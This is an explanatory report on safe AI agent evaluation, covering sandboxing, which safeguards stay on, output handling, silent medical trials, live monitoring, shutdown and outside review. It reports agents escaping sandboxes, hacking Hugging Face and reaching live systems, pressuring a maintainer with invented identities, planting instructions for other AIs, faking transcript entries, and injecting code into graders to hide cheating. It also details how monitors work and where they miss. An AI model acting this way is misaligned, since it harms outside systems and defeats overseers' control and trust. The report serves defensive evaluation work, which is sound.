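The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's summary of the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also communicated across isolation boundaries. OpenAI repaired software, tightened its network restrictions and informed the vendors and developers responsible.

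In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI added that it had found no easy way for agents to get out without its monitors noticing. This reassurance is limited, because there could still be a difficult way to get out unnoticed, or an easy way that the monitors would notice. A route that monitors notice is still dangerous if the agent can do harm before anyone stops it.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. In October, after a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research reported other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. A fix needs the same kind of test as the original boundary, ideally by the people who found the flaw.

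### The case against full disconnection

The main objection to cutting off internet access in every test is that some results would no longer apply to the real world. A criminal using a model can search the web, download tools and write to people, so a test that prevents this may underestimate what the model could help the criminal do. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which implies that it is necessary for some. If a model first gets access to the live web after release, its customers are in effect the first to test how it behaves there.

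The other objection is that limiting access is expensive and slows research. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused work in its research clusters whenever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. Safety research uses the same machines, so some of the delay affected work that might make models less dangerous. A small evaluator would find the expense and delay harder to bear, because it may not have the staff to build an offline web or an older secure system to fall back on.

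The developer pays for isolation, but outsiders suffer much of the harm when it fails. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and each of them presumably had to work out what had happened on its systems. Escapes also delay research, as OpenAI's pauses in August and September showed. Evaluators could reduce the cost of offline environments by sharing them, although a flaw in a shared environment would affect everyone who used it.

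The objection about realism is stronger, but it supports exceptions rather than open access for every run. A team can measure most of an agent's skill in a simulation and use the live internet only for the few questions that depend on it. By then the team will have seen how the agent behaves in safer settings and can use what it learned to shorten the list of targets.

Disconnection is also never quite complete. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's research systems still have some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor experiments. A team that thinks its network is sealed may stop checking those connections. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

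OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't said what those improvements would look like. Without a published standard, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a later decision to reconnect is due to better safeguards or to impatience with the current restrictions.

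## Choosing which safeguards stay on and what happens to outputs

The invoicing test keeps all the standard safeguards on, because fixing an old bug shouldn't trigger any of them. The security exercise on the closed network runs with safeguards off, so the sandbox has to stop actions that a classifier or a refusal might otherwise prevent. What a team wants to find out determines which safeguards it can remove and what it needs in their place.

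### Why testers switch safeguards off

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model 20 hacking tasks. The model refuses 16, fails at two and completes two, for a score of 10%. With its refusals removed, it completes 13, or 65%. A developer who saw only the lower score might give the model too little protection. Someone who found wording that got around the refusals, or who stole the weights and retrained the model to comply, would have access to much greater hacking ability than that score indicates.

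OpenAI runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers because it wants to estimate a model's maximum cyber capabilities and then design safeguards to match, according to its technical report on the July incident. For the same purpose, it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

A safeguard distorts the score only if it blocks or discourages an action, so one that just reports to a person can usually stay on. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the July evaluations. The measurement doesn't seem to have required leaving them off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

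Setting a classifier to report instead of block is not always a useful compromise. OpenAI's customer safeguards would have flagged the work on ExploitGym as unsafe even in well-behaved runs, because the assigned task was to write attacks. OpenAI's auto-review, in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they take effect, looks more promising. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

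### Three tests and what each permits

| | Test of capability | Test of the safeguards | Test of the system as users will meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could the model do for someone who got past its protections? | How hard is it to get past them? | What happens when people use the product? |
| Safeguards | Blocking safeguards off, often with a helpful-only variant; reporting stays on | The versions meant for release, all on, then one at a time | All on, exactly as in the release |
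| Harness and effort | The strongest harness available and generous time | The release harness, with skilled attackers who have time to adapt | The release harness, system prompt and usage limits |
| Conclusion it permits | The model can do at least this much | These attackers, with this much time, did or did not get through | On these tasks, the system caused harm or failed to help this often |
| Conclusion it does not permit | Customers will see this behaviour | Nobody can get through | The model is harmless if someone steals it, attacks it or puts it in another harness |

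A capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better harness or another hour might have turned a failure into a success. Testing safeguards one at a time matters because a strong classifier can hide weak refusal training. If the classifier blocks every attack, the team doesn't learn how the model would have responded, and an attacker who later gets past the classifier may face no other effective safeguard.

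A refusal also counts differently in each of the three tests. It is a failure, or at best missing data, in a capability test and a success in a safeguard test, while in a test of the whole system the score depends on the request. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. It passed agents that refused a malicious task outright and failed those that carried out any part of it. When the task was harmless but vaguely worded, it failed agents that refused and passed those that asked for clarification. A model that refused everything would therefore do well on the malicious tasks and badly on the rest.

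Seah and colleagues used a simple harness of their own, so their results apply to the models and not to any company's product. A developer testing its own product could use their scoring but would have to run the product's real harness and prompt.

### The hundredfold comparison

OpenAI measured a drop of more than a hundredfold in a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it used a production harness and system prompt instead of the short, generic system prompts it gives research models. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds.

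OpenAI published the result in a blog post and a technical report on 26 August. The blog post names the ChatGPT harness, while the technical report names Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. Both say that the tendency "can" drop this far, so the factor may be the best result rather than a typical one.

The comparison confirms how much a model's behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it also suggests a simple improvement to capability tests. A research harness could probably include the production prompt's instruction to leave outside systems alone. That instruction needn't make an agent any worse at attacking the permitted target, so including it probably wouldn't distort the measurement.

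But the comparison doesn't prove that the production version is safe, because OpenAI gives only the ratio between the two rates, not how often harm occurred in either version. If a model compromised outside infrastructure in 20% of research runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 200 compromises in 100,000 runs. If the original rate was 1%, the same reduction would leave 10 compromises in 100,000 runs.

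Very low rates are also hard to establish. Suppose a team runs the production version *n* times and sees no compromise. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 1%, and the team would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but July's agents shared what they found.

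OpenAI's evaluation covers one kind of task and measures only harm the model causes without being asked. It doesn't cover criminals who request harm and try to talk the model out of its instructions. Businesses that build on a model through its API often supply their own harness and prompt, so they can't assume they'll get the same reduction in harm. The production version needs its own safeguard test and a test of the whole system on the tasks customers will give it.

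### Replacing each safeguard with a tighter limit

When testers remove a safeguard to get a measurement, they should replace it with a tighter limit outside the model before the run starts. The reason, according to OpenAI's technical report, is that research work often lacks the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the company needs strong sandboxing and isolation to do it safely.

The new limit has to address the same harm as the old safeguard. Locking away the transcripts, for instance, is no substitute for a classifier that stopped attacks on strangers. Some suitable replacements are:

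- **Cyber classifier off:** the agent has no route to any machine except the listed targets.
- **Refusals removed:** fewer people get access, because the model will now help any of them with almost anything.
- **Production system prompt removed:** network filters and account permissions enforce the scope that the prompt described.
- **Automatic review of risky actions removed:** the agent's account has no elevated permissions, or a person approves each use of them.
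- **Usage limits lifted:** the run ends at a fixed time, whatever the agent is doing.

At the end of the test the order reverses. Staff restore the safeguard and only then loosen the outer limit.

The July 2026 evaluation at AISI broke this rule by combining disabled classifiers with open internet access. AISI says such choices are common in frontier evaluations, but together they removed one barrier inside the system and one outside it.

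Under the rule, AISI could have left the classifiers off and let the agents download tools from an approved list, but given them no way to open accounts or post anything. The agent then could not have used invented identities to pressure a maintainer or sent files to real people. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing, but its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. After the incident, AISI began building such controls into its cyber ranges too.

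It is less clear that AISI could have kept open internet access if it had left the classifiers on. The classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a model for cyberattacks, and a polite message from an invented volunteer may not look like an attack. The rule has a gap here because it covers only harms that the removed safeguard would have prevented. AISI concludes more broadly that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. An agent with an open connection therefore needs external limits even when every safeguard is on.

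OpenAI's July test nominally complied with the rule, but the isolation meant to replace the classifiers failed. A team should count a limit as a replacement only after someone has seriously tried to break it.

### Who may keep and use the outputs

Even a well-isolated test produces files that people later open, copy or forget about. In its July advice on AI agents, ASD (2026) lists model outputs among the layers an organisation should secure. How strictly to secure an output depends on how it could do harm. Code must run, a message must reach someone and advice must influence a decision before they do harm, but hazardous technical content, such as a method for making a toxin, can be harmful as soon as someone reads it.

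| Output | Who may see it | Storage | Permitted use | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The testers and a named reviewer | A store where nothing runs automatically and no other agent can read | Attack code only inside the sandbox; ordinary code elsewhere after review and a separate decision | Attack code once the team has confirmed the result and reported any real flaw; ordinary code on the company's usual schedule |
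| Messages to people | The testers, and the recipient if one gets out | A dummy outbox that cannot deliver | Scoring only | At the end of the test, unless a message got out |
| Advice | The assessors, but not the person making the decision | Apart from the patient's, client's or employee's file | Comparison with what actually happened | After that comparison, with personal details removed earlier if possible |
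| Hazardous technical content | Two cleared specialists | An encrypted machine with no network connection | Scoring only | As soon as both have scored it; the team keeps the scores and a note without technical detail |

The code store has to keep out other agents because an agent's output can be dangerous even if no person runs it. AISI found that its agent had tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. A colleague's coding assistant that searches every shared folder could follow such instructions by accident. Programs that grade the output are also at risk. OpenAI found that its models had tried to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container to hide that they had cheated.

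The simplest protection for messages is a tool that simulates sending them. All the tools in the joint international exercise simulated actions without performing them. Seah and colleagues accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on the outside world. If a real message gets out, deleting everything at the end of the test would be wrong, because the recipient needs to know what arrived. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there and to notify the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties itself. A tester in that position should save a sealed copy before removing the public one.

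The drawback of destroying hazardous content early is that nobody can check the score later. Having two specialists score the content separately gives some protection against mistakes. If they disagree, a third can review the content before anyone destroys it.

A transcript is harder to classify because it can contain all four kinds of output. Assessors usually need the whole transcript, since an agent's final answer may leave out a harmful step. The safest rule is to treat the transcript as strictly as its most dangerous part. But investigators may need records long after a test, as Anthropic did when it discovered its January break-in about seven months later. A team can keep records of times, accounts and network connections for a year or more and delete the dangerous passages much sooner.

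The authorisation should also specify whether the team may use the outputs to train another model. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place that held the original and submitted a copy. It earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. A team that trains a model on successful test outputs could teach it the same behaviour unless the team checks how the agent obtained them.

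### Shadow mode and silent trials

In shadow mode, a system runs on real inputs while staff record its outputs and nobody acts on them. Medical researchers usually call this a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patients' care or the institution's work. "Prospective" means the model makes predictions on new patients as they arrive, rather than on old records.

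*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model examined ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors treated the infants as usual without seeing the predictions. A separate research team ran the model on images from each visit and later collected the decisions about surgery. The program saved its output on the local computer and sent nothing over the internet.

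The researchers' main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original data | 20% of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
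| Silent trial in 2020, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same trial, after correcting the images | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Later silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On the new patients, the original model flagged every kidney as obstructed, mainly because the new images were PNG files and the original ones were JPEGs. Most of the lost performance came back when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model. They had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a larger share of their obstructed kidneys on the right, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

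They made this correction on the same 523 kidneys that had exposed the fault, so the figure of 0.85 may be somewhat too high. The later trial is a better check because it used newly collected images. The drop to 0.50 was extreme. *DEPLOYR*, which reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results, found performance generally several percentage points lower than on past data. Both results support running a silent trial before anyone relies on a model, even one that did well on past data.

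Hiding a model's predictions from doctors raises an ethical problem if the model is right. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses this problem for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where a silent model may produce warnings that doctors could have acted on. The Toronto trial is a good argument for starting silently, because doctors shown the original model's predictions would have received a warning about every infant. The argument weakens as evidence of accuracy builds up. A trial plan should therefore specify what result or date ends the silent period, and whether anyone may reveal a prediction earlier for a patient in danger.

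Privacy rules can make it difficult to alert clinicians to outputs that a test keeps hidden from them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow-mode evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, in which staff reviewed the outputs afterwards and anonymised all the data. The results were used to prepare a safety case. But if a reviewer noticed an abnormality that the radiologist had missed, anonymous data would presumably make it harder to find the patient.

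A silent trial can't show how people would respond to the output, because nobody acts on it. In the later Toronto trial, the model would have flagged about 290 of the 636 unobstructed kidneys and about 73 of the 75 obstructed ones, so roughly four warnings in five would have been false. Doctors might have begun to ignore the warnings, or trusted them too much and ordered unnecessary tests. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that evidence on such behaviour comes from how staff edit, override or accept the output, which requires showing it to them.

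A silent trial also can't establish that patients would be better off. The Toronto trial treated the surgeons' decisions as the correct answers, a limitation that Kwong and colleagues acknowledge. If the model had flagged an infant who needed an operation but never got one, the trial would have counted a false alarm. Even an objective outcome can change once people see the prediction. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently for six months to predict how long 1,052 admissions would last. If staff had seen the predictions, they might have planned discharges around them and changed how long patients stayed. *AI as an intervention* points to randomised trials, which compare care with and without the system, to measure the effect on patients.

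Researchers have not yet agreed on how to run silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI.

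Shadow mode works best for a system that gives one answer per case. The invoicing agent could propose a fix for each new bug while the engineers fix the same bug without seeing its proposal, and Martin Szabo could compare the two afterwards. With an agent that negotiates with suppliers, only the first message can be usefully compared, because the supplier replies to the employee and never sees what the agent wrote. If the testers invented the supplier's replies, they would be running a simulation.

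## Watching a test, stopping it and restarting it

In a silent trial, staff can review a model's outputs weeks later because nobody has acted on them. An agent with a command line acts during the test, so a reviewer who reads the log a week later may find that the harm is already done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) makes this point about the July break-in, which OpenAI discovered only a week later. A similar delay could be much more serious if agents attacked a bank or a hospital.

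### What testers record

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool actions, such as commands and file changes | What the agent did, step by step | Actions by programs the agent started, and entries it faked |
| Network traffic | Contact with outsiders or other agents, whatever the transcript contains | Why the agent made a connection, and misuse of an approved one |
| Available reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do | Intentions, sometimes before the agent acts on them | Aims the model doesn't write down or misdescribes |
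| Internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it produces each token | Signs of forbidden behaviour even when the text looks harmless | Behaviour unlike the examples used to build the detector |

Testers need more than one of these records because each can expose gaps in the others. If a transcript shows an agent listing files while the network log shows it sending data to an unknown recipient, one of the two is wrong. METR has found faked transcript entries, which is a good reason to compare the records.

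The agent must not have access to the monitoring records or the system that collects them. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

Written reasoning is the most informative of the four records when it is accurate. The agents in the July incident wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the automatic graders, so these attempts were easy to find afterwards. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research, including work at Anthropic, has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance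 that models learn to hide their intentions.

The alerts that finally ended the Hugging Face and AISI incidents came from ordinary security monitoring, which doesn't depend on a model's reasoning.

### Reviewing logs and monitoring live

Reviewing stored logs comes too late to stop a run, but it lets a reviewer see the whole run, use slow methods and search for patterns that nobody knew about at the time. Anthropic found its January break-in this way. AISI publishes a tool called Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

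Live monitoring can stop a run, but the decision has to be based on incomplete evidence. Five minutes into a security test, for example, an agent might scan a machine. The scan may be part of the task or the start of an attack on something outside it, and the difference may only become clear half an hour later. A team therefore needs live monitoring to limit the damage and later review to find what the monitor missed and improve the monitor.

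### OpenAI's staged monitoring

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on practical use by staff and on its most advanced training runs, and did not apply it to every run with tools. In August 2026 OpenAI described a broader arrangement with three stages:

1. **A detector on everything.** Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. **Automated investigation of what the detector flags.** Increasingly sophisticated and expensive systems examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They search for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
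3. **People.** If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.

An invented example shows why the stages help. Suppose agents take a million actions, 20 of them dangerous. The detector flags 18 of the 20, along with 1% of the harmless actions, or about 10,000. The investigators recognise 17 of the 18 as dangerous and dismiss 99% of the false alarms. Staff then have about 117 cases to examine instead of a million.

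The detector is the weak point. In this example it missed two dangerous actions, and no amount of spending on better investigators would have found them, because investigators examine only the actions it flags. Setting the detector to flag more actions would probably catch some of those it missed, but it would also raise the cost by giving investigators more to examine.

OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model to produce output). At that rate, monitoring an evaluation that uses $50,000 of inference would add about $10,000, though OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be about 10% of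 its total inference compute.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of the model with tools, including ordinary work by staff.

### What an agent can do in an hour

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

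An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that hour. If 1,200 agents worked at the same pace, about as many as METR found on the July message board, they would take 432,000.

Pausing could take longer than the hour. The 30 minutes for the alert start only once the monitoring system has surfaced the activity, so any delay before that adds to the total. The alert time is also a target, and the pause depends on people. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes responders as "required" to pause, but OpenAI's own word is "expected". Pausing could also take less time, since an alert could arrive within a minute and a responder could act on it at once.

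Even taking the full hour would have been much faster than the response in July. The first runs were stopped five and a half hours after the decisive alert on 19 July. In that time, the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of the computer that hosted the package service. Pausing the runs after 30 minutes would have prevented both.

For other harms an hour is too long. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems in about that time. Software has to block an action automatically if it can do lasting harm before a person could respond. In most tests, this applies to:

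- contacting a person or address that is not on the approved list
- publishing code or files that strangers can download
- using a credential that staff did not issue for the run
- deleting or overwriting data that has no copy
- copying the model's weights
- changing the logs, the monitor or the sandbox's own limits

A program can enforce most of these rules just by comparing an address or credential with a list, without judging the agent's intent. This matters most in cyber evaluations, because a rule about destinations leaves the agent free to attack the permitted target.

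A blocked action should still raise an alert, because an agent that fails once may try another way. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service. Agents reached the internet through that service less than two days later.

An automatic pause suits suspicious behaviour that is harder to classify, such as an agent exploring files it doesn't seem to need. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that follows the whole course of an agent's work and can pause the session if the agent seems to be getting round a limit. The user then examines the case and can let the work continue. Forty unnecessary half-hour pauses would waste only 20 hours of agent time, which is little for a team with thousands of runs. In a risky test, somebody other than the researcher waiting for the result should decide whether to continue.

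### The estimate of a day's warning

OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, since a day is far longer than the half hour that responders now have, but the estimate has several limits.

OpenAI says that, for its reviews of past runs, it used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitor has the same improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had already been adjusted to catch, which makes the test easier to pass. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how many other alerts the team would have had to deal with that day.

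The agents reached the internet on 8 July and breached Hugging Face on 11 July. An alert on 9 July would also fit OpenAI's estimate of "more than a day", but it would have come too late to keep the agents inside the sandbox.

The estimate is good evidence that the July attack was detectable, but whether OpenAI would have prevented it depends on what the responders would have done. An alert doesn't stop a run by itself, and after the one on 27 June, on-call staff let the run continue.

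A stronger test would use behaviour that the monitor's builders had never seen. AISI's red team has begun attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies and published early lessons in July 2026.

### Stopping a run

Many people should be able to stop a test, but only a few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. In the invoicing test, Ivo Brandt or Carys Lowe can cut off the agent without asking anyone, but only Ruth Pell can approve a restart.

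The responders OpenAI pages can now end the relevant experiments. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

Responders also have to find everything they need to stop, which took OpenAI several days in July. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all workloads for the research model's family were shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. To make later stops faster, the company is building a tool that can halt evaluations across the organisation by workload, type of agent or task.

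A shutdown drill can reveal such gaps while nothing dangerous is running. For the invoicing test, Lowe could replace the agent with a harmless script that writes the time to a file every second and starts another program that does the same. Pell triggers a false alert without warning Brandt, preferably in the evening. Lowe then checks four things:

- how long it took from the alert to the last entry in the script's file
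- whether the other program stopped too
- whether the run's credential still works
- whether the logs survived

If the program the agent started is still writing, Brandt has stopped only the agent. If Brandt didn't see the alert, the team needs another person on call or an automatic stop. Lowe should repeat the drill after any change to the harness or the staff rota.

In a real incident, responders should cut the connections first, then freeze the machines and copy their contents before deleting anything. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised package service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 20 July its responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

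OpenAI's responders also used preserved files to explain the incident. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials in the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The affected organisation may also hold much of the record. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to a commentary in SC Media.

Evidence can be dangerous if other agents can reach it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Copies of such material therefore belong in a store that no agent can read, and responders should replace every key the material contains.

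Responders should notify Pell, the risk owner, immediately. They should then tell the owner of any outside system the agent may have touched, even if the facts are still uncertain, because that owner may be able to limit the damage. The owner's reply may also help the investigation, as Hugging Face's did. Software vendors need to know about flaws in their products, and an outside tester should tell the model's developer. The law may also set a deadline for telling the authorities, as California's and New York's rules on safety incidents do.

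### What had to change before tests resumed

Soon after OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, agents escaped through a different flaw from the one its staff had fixed. Before restarting, the team needed not only to repair the known fault but also to understand what the agents had been doing and test whether the new boundary would hold.

After July, AISI strengthened its security, made staff justify internet access and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, though it said some security work remained. On 23 October, it published its investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The restart therefore seems to have depended mainly on stronger limits rather than on a finished explanation of the model's behaviour.

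In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it hardened its research environments, had red teams attack them and extended its monitoring to more runs. OpenAI let other work resume job by job, but its largest planned run had to meet a stricter standard and was still on hold on 26 August. Before going ahead with that run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

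OpenAI placed stricter limits on the research model behind most of the July attack. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of that model and any models derived from it, and moved the affected versions into restricted storage.

In September, OpenAI again paused work on its most advanced models after the training run that reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured filter. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune. The changes this time included tighter network filters and fixes for flaws that OpenAI's red-teaming agents had found. Meeting the August restart conditions had evidently not exposed the faulty filter. A restart condition such as "harden the environment" is easier to meet than "show that a forbidden request fails at each layer", but it gives less protection.

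Starting in July, Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and its internal ones only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and that most reinforcement learning had since resumed.

Press accounts conflict on whether the external evaluations have resumed. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed them after introducing new safeguards. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* found no date in Anthropic's post for lifting the pause, and described only the internal tests as running again. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* also reports that they resumed, and lists the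 new safeguards as hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for outside firms. These safeguards fit the cause reasonably well, since Anthropic and Irregular had both failed to notice an open connection. Gizmodo also mentions work to detect and repair weaknesses in the sandboxes.

### The record each run should leave

Evaluators often discover faults in a test environment long after the test. Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one evaluation scenario, so every run of that scenario became suspect. The SC Media commentary raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers such a fault three months later can tell which runs it affected. Often the logs have expired by then, or someone changed a setting without recording which jobs used it.

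The commentary recommends a dated record for every run. It should include the harness version, the network access in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the run shared its environment with others, and where the evidence is. It also borrows from the way companies track changes to live software, where a later reviewer needs to know who approved a configuration and what changed. For one run of the invoicing test, the record might contain the following:

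| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and date | Run 31, 4 February 2027, 10:12 to 11:47 |
| Version | Model build 4.2, harness 1.7, all standard safeguards on |
| Target | Copy of the invoicing code made on 28 January |
| Network access | None intended; test requests to the internet and the live program failed at 10:12 |
| Shared services | Log collector only; no other run on the same machine |
| Approver | Ruth Pell, under the authorisation that expires on 12 February |
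| Changes since run 30 | Carys Lowe added a missing test package |
| Stops and restarts | Ivo Brandt stopped the run at 10:58 when logs ceased; Pell approved the restart at 11:20 |
| Evidence | Storage reference for the transcript, network log and proposed fix |

The network line contains both the intended setting and the result of a test, because the two can differ, as they did in Irregular's environments. The harness can send the test requests automatically at the start of each run, which takes a few seconds.

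Suppose Lowe discovers in April that the package she added on 4 February has a security flaw. The line on changes shows that only runs 31 to 60 used it, so she has 30 transcripts to review instead of 60. Without such records, she would have to review all 60 or reconstruct the history from memory. This saves little work in a test of this size but could save a great deal in a review like Anthropic's, which began with 141,006 runs.

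## Giving outside reviewers access

Carys Lowe could trace a faulty package to 30 runs because she works for the company that keeps the records, but an outside reviewer sees only what the developer agrees to show. Developers invite reviewers partly because they can't publish all the information that matters to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Reviewers can examine it in confidence and publish their conclusions.

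### Five levels of access

| Access | What the reviewer can find out | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | How the product handles ordinary requests and attempts to misuse it | Little more than with any customer, apart from an early leak about the product |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | Misuse by the reviewer's staff or by someone who steals their login; harm to outsiders if the reviewer's sandbox fails |
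| Sight of the model's reasoning | Whether the model recognises a test or deliberately does badly | Clues to how the developer trained the model, and text that a rival could train on |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, and how staff dealt with alerts | Loss of trade secrets, and publicity for its mistakes |
| Work inside the developer's premises | How training, monitoring and decisions work in practice, including problems nobody thought to ask about | All of the above, plus staff time and confidences that slip out in conversation |

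By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that it intends to release, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gives them more access when an evaluation requires it. For example, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judged how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

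OpenAI has let several organisations read its models' reasoning. Reading it can expose sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do when it detects a test.

Some reviewers work mainly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models. METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of review can find a flaw in an argument, but the reviewer has to trust that the documents are complete.

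OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, so its researchers first retrained the model to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. It changed the experiment in response to some recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the deepest level of access. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, says a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier. The facts support this, since the agents first got out during training and OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's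 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a reviewer with only a login can't see those procedures.

### The US review of ChatGPT Agent in 2025

Governments have been testing unreleased models for some years. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. Anthropic took part under a voluntary agreement.

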